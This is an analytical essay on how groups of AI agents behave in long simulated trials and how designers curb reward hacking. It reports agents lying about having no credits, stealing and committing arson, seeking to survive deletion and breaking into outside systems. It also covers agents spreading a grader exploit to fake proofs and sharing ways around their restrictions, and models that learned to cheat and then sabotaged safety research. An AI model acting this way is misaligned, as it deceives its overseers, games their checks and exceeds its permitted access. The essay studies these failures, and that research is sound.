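The thirteen agents on the island each explored alone, and the models in the reward-seeking studies interacted with graders, not one another. But companies may leave many agents in the same setting for weeks. Each agent then has to adapt to what the others write, buy, vote for or steal, much as the hide-and-seek teams adapted to each other's forts and ramps.

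Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for businesses, has run two long trials of this kind. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe the first in *Emergence World*. Ten language-model agents lived in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions, and differed only in the models that ran the agents.

### Five towns with the same rules

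Each town had more than 40 places, New York's weather, live news and access to the internet. The agents had over 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. An agent had to go to the library to do research and to the town hall to vote. Each agent kept a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships, so a quarrel could last for days.

An agent died if its energy ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. It could earn more in a regular contest, where agents presented their recent work and voted on who deserved a grant. It could also ask for a gift or steal. Any agent could propose a law, a new tool or the removal of another agent, and a proposal passed with 70% approval.

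| Models in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 15 | 7 |

Crimes here are punches, thefts and arson. The counts come from Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*, and are best read as rough. Akkil and colleagues list only 237 violations for the mixed town, and they attribute 28 arsons to one of its agents, Flora, in one passage and 56 in another.

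The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inaction. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. The Grok agents were hitting one another within hours, which led to threats and thefts, and all ten were dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they cast no votes and didn't do what they needed to survive, and they died within seven days. A safety test that counted only crimes would have ranked their town second safest.

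It would also have missed the worst behaviour in the Claude town. Agents there told several others that they had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent one, although the town's ledger showed that they had unspent credits. The count of 18 is somewhat inflated, since one lie sent to five agents counts as five.

### The same model in different company

The mixed town had two agents running on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model broke the rules there and in a town of its own.

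| Model | Share of actions that broke the rules in its own town | Share in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

Emergence AI highlights the last row and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its neighbours. All three of Claude's violations came from one agent, Kade. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole Flora's credits twice. That looks more like retaliation than learning a new norm.

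Kade's record is also very little evidence of a difference between the towns. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a violation, but even at its mixed-town rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions, it would have had about a one in four chance of doing so. The other nine agents in the Claude town committed no crimes either, so the difference may well be real, though it still rests on a single feud.

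The Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction. At the rate in their own town, they would have committed about 105 violations in the mixed town, but they committed 10. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, as Akkil and colleagues suggest, or there may have been fewer agents ready to retaliate.

Roles could also explain part of the drop. Grok ran only three of the ten characters in the mixed town, whereas its rate in the Grok town also covers more combative characters, such as Anchor, whose instructions recommended physical confrontations. But Anchor ran on Gemini in the mixed town and broke the rules only three times, while Flora and Mira, on the same model, broke them 216 times between them. Neither the model nor the role alone was enough to predict what an agent would do. The researchers would have to run the mixed town many times and move the models between characters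 to separate the effects of model and role from the influence of the other agents in the town.

### A second run with staged shocks

Emergence AI released the results of a second trial in September 2026. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the researchers ran seven towns for 16 days and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents believed that people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion.

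According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, one of the shocks was a false claim that lawmakers were preparing to close the towns. The report also describes a town of Grok agents that ended on the fourth day, after its inhabitants failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. The first Grok town also lasted about four days, which is the closest the two trials came to a repeated result.

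The agents' language also changed. GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while a town of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents became wordy and full of jargon. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, called this deeply worrying and saw clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent.

The short messages may have a more ordinary explanation than concealment. The agents' instructions in the first trial included a warning that empty talk would reduce their energy and influence. If the second trial kept that warning, brevity was a sensible response to it. Similar alarms have also been raised before. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, describes how reports of agents seeking private channels on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, recalled an earlier scare about bots with a "secret language". A better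 test of concealment would be to tell some agents that people were reading their messages and others that nobody was, then compare how clearly they wrote.

The shocks need the same kind of comparison. An agent that hears its town is about to close may look for ways to survive because of the news, or it may have been about to do so anyway. Telling these apart would require a matching town that never received the news, and neither press account describes one.

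### How much the set-up decided

Punching in Emergence World is hardly an emergent strategy, because the designers gave every agent tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. They wanted to create moral dilemmas. They described arson as an extreme crime, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". In the main instructions, they listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, which agents needed, but also wrote that physical violence is criminal.

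The roles pushed in the same direction. The conflict mediator had to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist had to "take what you can". A sceptic can fairly say that the models performed a drama Emergence AI had written. But that doesn't explain why different models behaved so differently in the same setup, so the comparison between models is the more useful result. It shows how they respond when someone presents them with a temptation, but not whether they would think of arson by themselves.

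The agents also did things they had no dedicated tool for, such as making the false claims of poverty. In the mixed town, Lovely, an agent running on Claude, published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, in which it cited four earlier papers by the town's agents and made four predictions with probabilities attached. Lovely also built a brick monument to agents that had died. Nobody had asked for either, but they were not wholly spontaneous, because the instructions had praised scientific discovery and Lovely's role was to preserve the town's history.

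The agents invented less than hopeful researchers might have expected. They could write new tools and add them to their town by vote, but across all five towns they added only two and used them nine times in total. In the mixed town, the agents voted to create a new member. The town's records listed the proposal as implemented, and the surviving agents spent several days preparing a welcome, but no new member ever appeared.

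The number of runs is another weakness. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and found the broad outcome consistent, but they report figures from one run each. Suppose that "several" means three, and that a town collapsed every time. The true chance of collapse could still be as low as 37%, since

0.37³ ≈ 5%

Ten agents in the same town affect one another, so they don't count as ten independent tests. One punch can start a chain of retaliation, so a few chance events early on could account for hundreds of crimes. For this reason, Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models. The models were also mostly cheaper versions rather than each company's best.

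Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the answer. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* says the company sells agents and systems that coordinate them. It also quotes Nitta arguing for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system obeys certain rules. The company's post ends with the same recommendation. This is no reason to dismiss the observations, especially as the company says it is releasing its prompts and logs. But no town had such a layer, so the trials provide no evidence that it would work.

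### One flaw and two unplanned responses

Google DeepMind's study of 100 agents, also from September 2026, used a much plainer setting. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical statements. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof its checker accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would reject any attempt.

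The agents solved 37 of the problems honestly in just under an hour. Then one of them found a weakness in the checker, which did not fully verify that an accepted proof established the statement the researchers intended. The agent's false proofs went into the library, and other agents that studied them to learn good technique learned the trick instead. Within about 27 minutes, they had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, some of which were open questions in mathematics.

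Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that nine agents used the flaw readily, five used it after hesitating, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed it. Among the 38 that knew about it, more objected (24) than cheated (14).

The rules of the contest help explain the five converts. A problem closed for good once the system accepted a proof, so an honest agent that needed half an hour for a proof would have found every problem already closed. Some agents also noticed that the threatened penalties never came and concluded that the warning was a bluff. They had learned what the grader actually accepted, and a reward-seeking model acts on that knowledge.

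Nobody had told the other 24 agents to object, but some did. One warned its peers privately, filed bug reports and stopped work until somebody restored the contest's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Several proposed repairs that went beyond banning the particular trick. They recommended checking, in isolation, that an agent had proved the theorem it was given. Some of the agents that had cheated also sent in suggestions.

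None of this had any effect during the run, because the agents could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and no person was watching the channel for complaints. The helpful surprise saved none of the 34 results that the harmful one spoiled, though the researchers could read the reports afterwards.

The whistleblowing is encouraging, but less so if the agents objected partly because they thought somebody was assessing them. One objector guessed that the problems were there to test the agents' alignment, and others may have suspected the same without mentioning it. A sceptic could add that the models were trained on many stories about whistleblowers, and that the instructions had already specified which side was right.

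The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, although the proportions may depend on details such as which agent looked in the library first. A single model produced the cheats, the converts and the objectors. Each agent had its own mathematical persona, but they all shared the same training and rules. Someone who saw one copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse to cheat in a test would have learned little about what a hundred copies would do.

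### Agents that gave up their own runs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into an outside company's systems while pursuing a test score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the episode over six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

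Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes a case from METR in which an agent questioned whether an experiment was worth the rest of its running time. Other agents repeatedly encouraged it, and it eventually went ahead with the experiment, although this would effectively end its run.

Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses. Training might have made the agent so agreeable that it gave in to pressure. The agent might have picked up a pattern of self-sacrifice from human writing. Or developers might have trained it in groups, with a reward for shared success. A simpler possibility is that an agent with little chance of finishing its own task loses almost nothing by stopping.

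Researchers could test these explanations by replaying the situation. If agreeableness is the cause, the agent should refuse more often when fewer messages urge it on. If it learned to value the group's success, it should volunteer without any urging. If it has merely given up on its task, it should become reluctant when the task gets easier. Until somebody runs these tests, the case shows that one agent can talk another out of its assigned goal, but not why the persuasion worked.

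A superficially similar case occurred in Emergence World's mixed town, where Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira gave a different reason in its diary, calling the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Both agents ended their own activity, but Mira did so after its relationships and the town's government had broken down, and no group stood to gain from its removal in the same way.

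### From simulated towns to real deployments

Most businesses don't use agents as peers, as Emergence World did in its towns. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. Emergence World's results are therefore more relevant to arrangements that companies may try next than to most of those they have now.

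A simulated town also lacks the people, accounts and consequences of a real workplace. *Agents of Chaos* comes closer. It reports eleven case studies from a two-week trial in which agents had real email, chat and files. Case studies are good for discovering what can go wrong, but like the towns, they can't establish how often it does.

Some of what happened in the simulations has also happened outside them. Clark reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in June 2026, although they were only supposed to read the web. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. These agents made their own channel, whereas DeepMind's agents spread a trick through a library the researchers had provided. The similar behavior makes it much more credible that shared shortcuts are a general problem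 for groups of agents with a score to reach, but no comparable incident outside the simulations backs up the arson result.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes from real cases that agents that are safe alone are often unsafe in groups. The DeepMind study supports this, since it took only one agent to find the flaw. If each of 100 agents independently had a 1% chance of finding it, there would have been a 63% chance that at least one would. Anderson also warns that copies of a model may misbehave together. Some of DeepMind's agents did, but more resisted than joined in.

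The towns are less informative about early warning. Akkil and colleagues argue that the towns had diverged within a week, so operators might be able to predict trouble from the first few days. In its post, the company concludes nearly the opposite, that groups reach tipping points so suddenly that monitoring may be too slow. Both conclusions rest on five histories whose outcomes the researchers already knew. In the Claude town, a classifier looking for violations flagged nothing on the first nine dates in the log, then flagged 29 actions, 18 of which were confirmed lies about credits. This is a small practical example of the argument that inspecting a changing system cannot guarantee how it will behave later.

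The classifier, which was itself a language model, flagged 28 actions in the mixed town as deceptive. The researchers checked these against the town's records and confirmed 12, found 7 to be false alarms and could not verify the other 9. Across the towns, the false alarms included truthful complaints about another agent's theft or arson. A company that acted on such flags automatically could punish its whistleblowers.

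In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University says that Emergence World is useful for stress-testing possibilities but does not directly forecast how agents will behave. That seems right. A simulated town can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for and show that two models respond differently to the same temptation. Estimating how likely such a failure is at a bank or a hospital would require many runs with that institution's own tools, permissions and incentives.

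In the same article, Adrian Kosowski of the AI company Pathway asked whether a group of agents achieves more than one agent working for longer on the same budget. None of these studies answers that question. In the DeepMind study, 100 agents found 37 honest proofs and one damaging flaw. A single agent with 100 times as long might have found just as many proofs, and perhaps the flaw too, but there would have been no other agents to learn the flaw from it or to object.

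## How designers try to keep useful surprises and prevent harmful ones

DeepMind's hundred agents had no trick to spread until the checker accepted a false proof. A designer who finds such a flaw in time can remove it. Designers can also change what an agent learns from a loophole, train it to have better habits, or let it explore only where mistakes do little harm. Any of these measures may also prevent some useful inventions.

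### Finding flawed tasks before training

Most of the evidence on repair comes from software tasks. Each task has a description of a fault, a set of tests that decide the reward, and a reference fix. People usually wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may also accept fixes that don't work.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested how often a language model could pass a coding task's tests without properly fixing the fault. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote patches meant to do this. Rajan ran the passing patches alongside the reference fix and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on any input tried. Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8%. One patch, for a fault in handling binary data, returned the word "memoryview" every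 time.

These attackers had seen part of the reference fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32.0% of the tasks. The figure falls to 10.2% if only inputs mentioned in the task description count. A flaw rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker and a definition of a hack.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 training tasks that had already passed the usual check, in which the tests must fail before the reference fix and pass after it. In 30% of them, a plausible but wrong fix earned full reward.

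Developers also check environments for leaked answers and impossible tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says its developers delete later versions of the software, where an agent could find the finished fix. A "hack agent" then probes each environment for anything they missed. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that some automatically generated tasks required an agent to interpret images but gave it no working tool for this, so it could earn reward by making up a plausible answer. Its developers concluded that, at their model's size, exploits came mainly from defects in tasks and graders, not from strategic deception. This is encouraging because such defects are easier to fix than a model's motives.

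### What repair achieves

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), stronger protection for the grader, restricted access to files and other changes cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks that agents completed fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that they could usually do the work without exploits.

Removing flaws before training may make little difference to what a model learns. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small model on the same 250 short programming tasks. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing a stricter set of about 105 per task. The loose tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the copies trained with the strict tests did only 0.20 points better, and Zhang could rule out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points.

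About half of the programs that the loose tests wrongly rewarded had real bugs. But the model had already written the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and they did not become more common over 400 training steps. This suggests that the loose tests were mostly rewarding ordinary mistakes rather than teaching the model a trick.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit with larger models and longer tasks. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 62.0% of test problems after training on one unrepaired dataset and 65.0% after training on a repaired selection from three. The extra sources may explain part of that gap. But when only the training data changed, removing bad tasks and strengthening weak tests both improved results on new problems. An agent that can search a whole software project probably has more to gain from a loose test than a small model writing one function does.

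### Good solutions that stricter tests reject

A test can also reject a correct solution, and this is how repair can cost useful inventions. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits. Of those that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the reference fix itself. If a designer added three such tests without checking them, and their faults were independent, the chance that all three would accept the correct fix would be

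0.381³ ≈ 5.5%

Running each new test on the reference fix catches these errors. With this check, Rajan's procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set. But a test that accepts the reference fix may still reject another correct solution that nobody thought of.

Every added test is another chance to reject a good program. If each test had a 1% chance of rejecting a particular unusual but correct program, the program would pass all of 3 tests 97% of the time, but all of 105 tests only 35% of the time. When it failed, training would teach the agent to avoid it. The real loss would be smaller because tests overlap.

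Requiring agents' patches to match the reference fix would be worse, because it would reject harmless patches too. Rajan examined 169 patches that had passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the task description. A reviewing model classified 60 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the description more closely than the reference did.

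Liu and colleagues found 1,233 tasks whose tests required behaviour that was missing from the description. They kept the tests and rewrote the descriptions to specify what the agent has to achieve without prescribing a method.

### Permitting the exploit during training

Designers can't fix every loophole, so they also try to limit what an agent learns from those that remain. The best-known evidence that this matters is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers told models about certain exploits, in the prompt or through extra training documents, then trained them in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those exploits worked.

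The models learned to cheat on tests, and the misbehaviour spread well beyond programming. They pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable. They still exploited the tests but did not become broadly misaligned, probably because they were following instructions instead of breaking rules.

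In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both effects with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at ways to cheat. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by combining an automated audit with two scenarios, one in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across training runs. Those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes also kept misalignment low.

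Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described exploits as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers supported this view even when the researchers argued against it. But after learning to cheat, the model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. The model's stated beliefs therefore did not reliably predict how later training would change it.

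The UK AI Security Institute's replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, was less encouraging about inoculation prompting. It describes six training runs of a small Olmo model, each with a different prompt about cheating. The model learned to exploit the tests in every run, and permission to cheat had no clear benefit. With only one run per prompt, chance could easily have hidden an effect.

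Inoculation prompting should suppress few useful new strategies, because it leaves an agent free to try anything. Its main drawback is that the agent gets a lot of practice at exploiting graders.

### Training for good traits

OpenAI has tested whether good behaviour can spread as widely as bad behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. They rewarded fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, while a comparison model received the same amount of standard training.

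The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were separate from its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, which are probably a better guide to everyday behaviour.

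The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they saw no significant improvement on the ten evaluations. The traits also carried over between subjects. Another model's added conversations were only about health, yet it scored 0.400 for avoiding exploits on impossible programming tasks, while the comparison model scored 0.136. A perfect score is 1, so the model still cheated a lot.

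Good traits don't always survive later training that rewards the opposite. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught five rules to gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. One rule was never to game an evaluation. They then trained the model in programming environments that rewarded exploits. It learned to exploit tests on new programming tasks, even when the team kept rewarding it for following the rules. It still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike those in training.

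In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests reworded as maths problems. Of its harmful answers, 92% followed reasoning that its rules did not apply, for example because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was 34% after the same training. Designers can't count on a model's good traits to make up for broken graders.

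Training may also weaken a good habit by never rewarding it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams with a shared reward for results. Its agents still refused nearly all harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to people. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting, though their experiments did not isolate the cause.

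It is hard to tell how much trait training reduces useful novelty. OpenAI's trait-trained model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5% for the comparison model, and a more cautious agent may also try fewer unusual ideas. But the trained model solved more problems on a software engineering test, 30.5% compared with 23.4%, so the training had not made it less capable, though neither result measures inventiveness.

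### Exploring in one setting and working in another

The island researchers suggest letting agents explore freely in contained simulations and giving them strict instructions for real work. This approach could preserve the most novelty, because agents can try anything in a simulation without hurting anyone. It will work only if agents apply the useful skills they learn to real tasks without also continuing to improvise.

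Prompts can sometimes confine a habit to particular situations. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers added a line about a loophole to the prompt during training only. Two models exploited the loophole in nearly all their attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the line. Similarly, Hacker Opus behaved normally in most situations where no grader was visible.

However, the habit can return. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that inoculated models behaved well with ordinary prompts but became misaligned again, to some degree, when told "You write insecure code". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern after several common remedies, using prompts that resembled the training data:

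| What the researchers did | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed 20% insecure code with harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Trained on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Explained that the insecure code was for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Developers who tested only ordinary prompts would have judged all three models safe. The first model's trigger was a request to put the answer in Python code. If one request in 20 contained that trigger, about 1% of the model's answers would be misaligned as a result.

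Even an instruction that forbids a behaviour can trigger it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a prompt telling them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The models almost never called themselves Hitler without a prompt of this kind, but they often did when a new prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. This is a serious problem for plans that rely on strict instructions in deployment, because an instruction that forbids a behaviour can closely resemble the one that allowed it. The effects varied between training runs, and in one test they were weaker when a model had trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning.

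An agent may also misjudge whether its setting is real or simulated. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. Teaching an agent that anything is allowed in a simulation would make such a mistake more dangerous.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by deploying what an agent discovered instead of the agent itself. People can check and use a program that AlphaEvolve has found without running AlphaEvolve again. The island agents wrote down their techniques as text, so people could check a technique and then give it to a different agent that never had permission to improvise. But that agent might be worse at adapting the technique to new conditions, and this approach works only if somebody can check the discovery.

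### When people can't judge the strategy

Checking can be difficult even in software. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark that engineers had already spent 404 hours repairing. An attacker could hack 23 of them, and for another 35 it produced a patch that passed, but the checks could not show whether the patch was correct. When two models separately reviewed the 169 unusual patches from the earlier training set, they agreed only 79% of the time on whether a patch was wrong. Reviewers could compare these patches with a reference fix, which might not exist for a truly new strategy.

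An agent might find a way of routing goods through a simulated warehouse that would save $8,000 a month, but nobody can explain why it works. It could be a real discovery, or it could depend on an error in the simulator, as box surfing did. Designers can't repair an error they haven't identified, and they can't sensibly decide whether to allow the strategy without knowing whether it exploits one. A cautious agent might drop the strategy, which would waste a good idea if it was sound.

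More simulation helps, but it can reveal only the failures that the simulator can represent. If a failure would cost $1 million, the strategy is worth using only when its chance of failing in a given month is below about 0.8%. By a standard rule of thumb, a strategy that has not failed in n independent trials plausibly has a failure rate no higher than about 3/n. The designers would therefore need about 375 simulated months without a failure.

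A trial in one real warehouse could reveal other surprises, as long as any failure there stayed small and showed up quickly. If the harm might be slow, widespread or irreversible, a small trial could look like a success long after the damage had begun.
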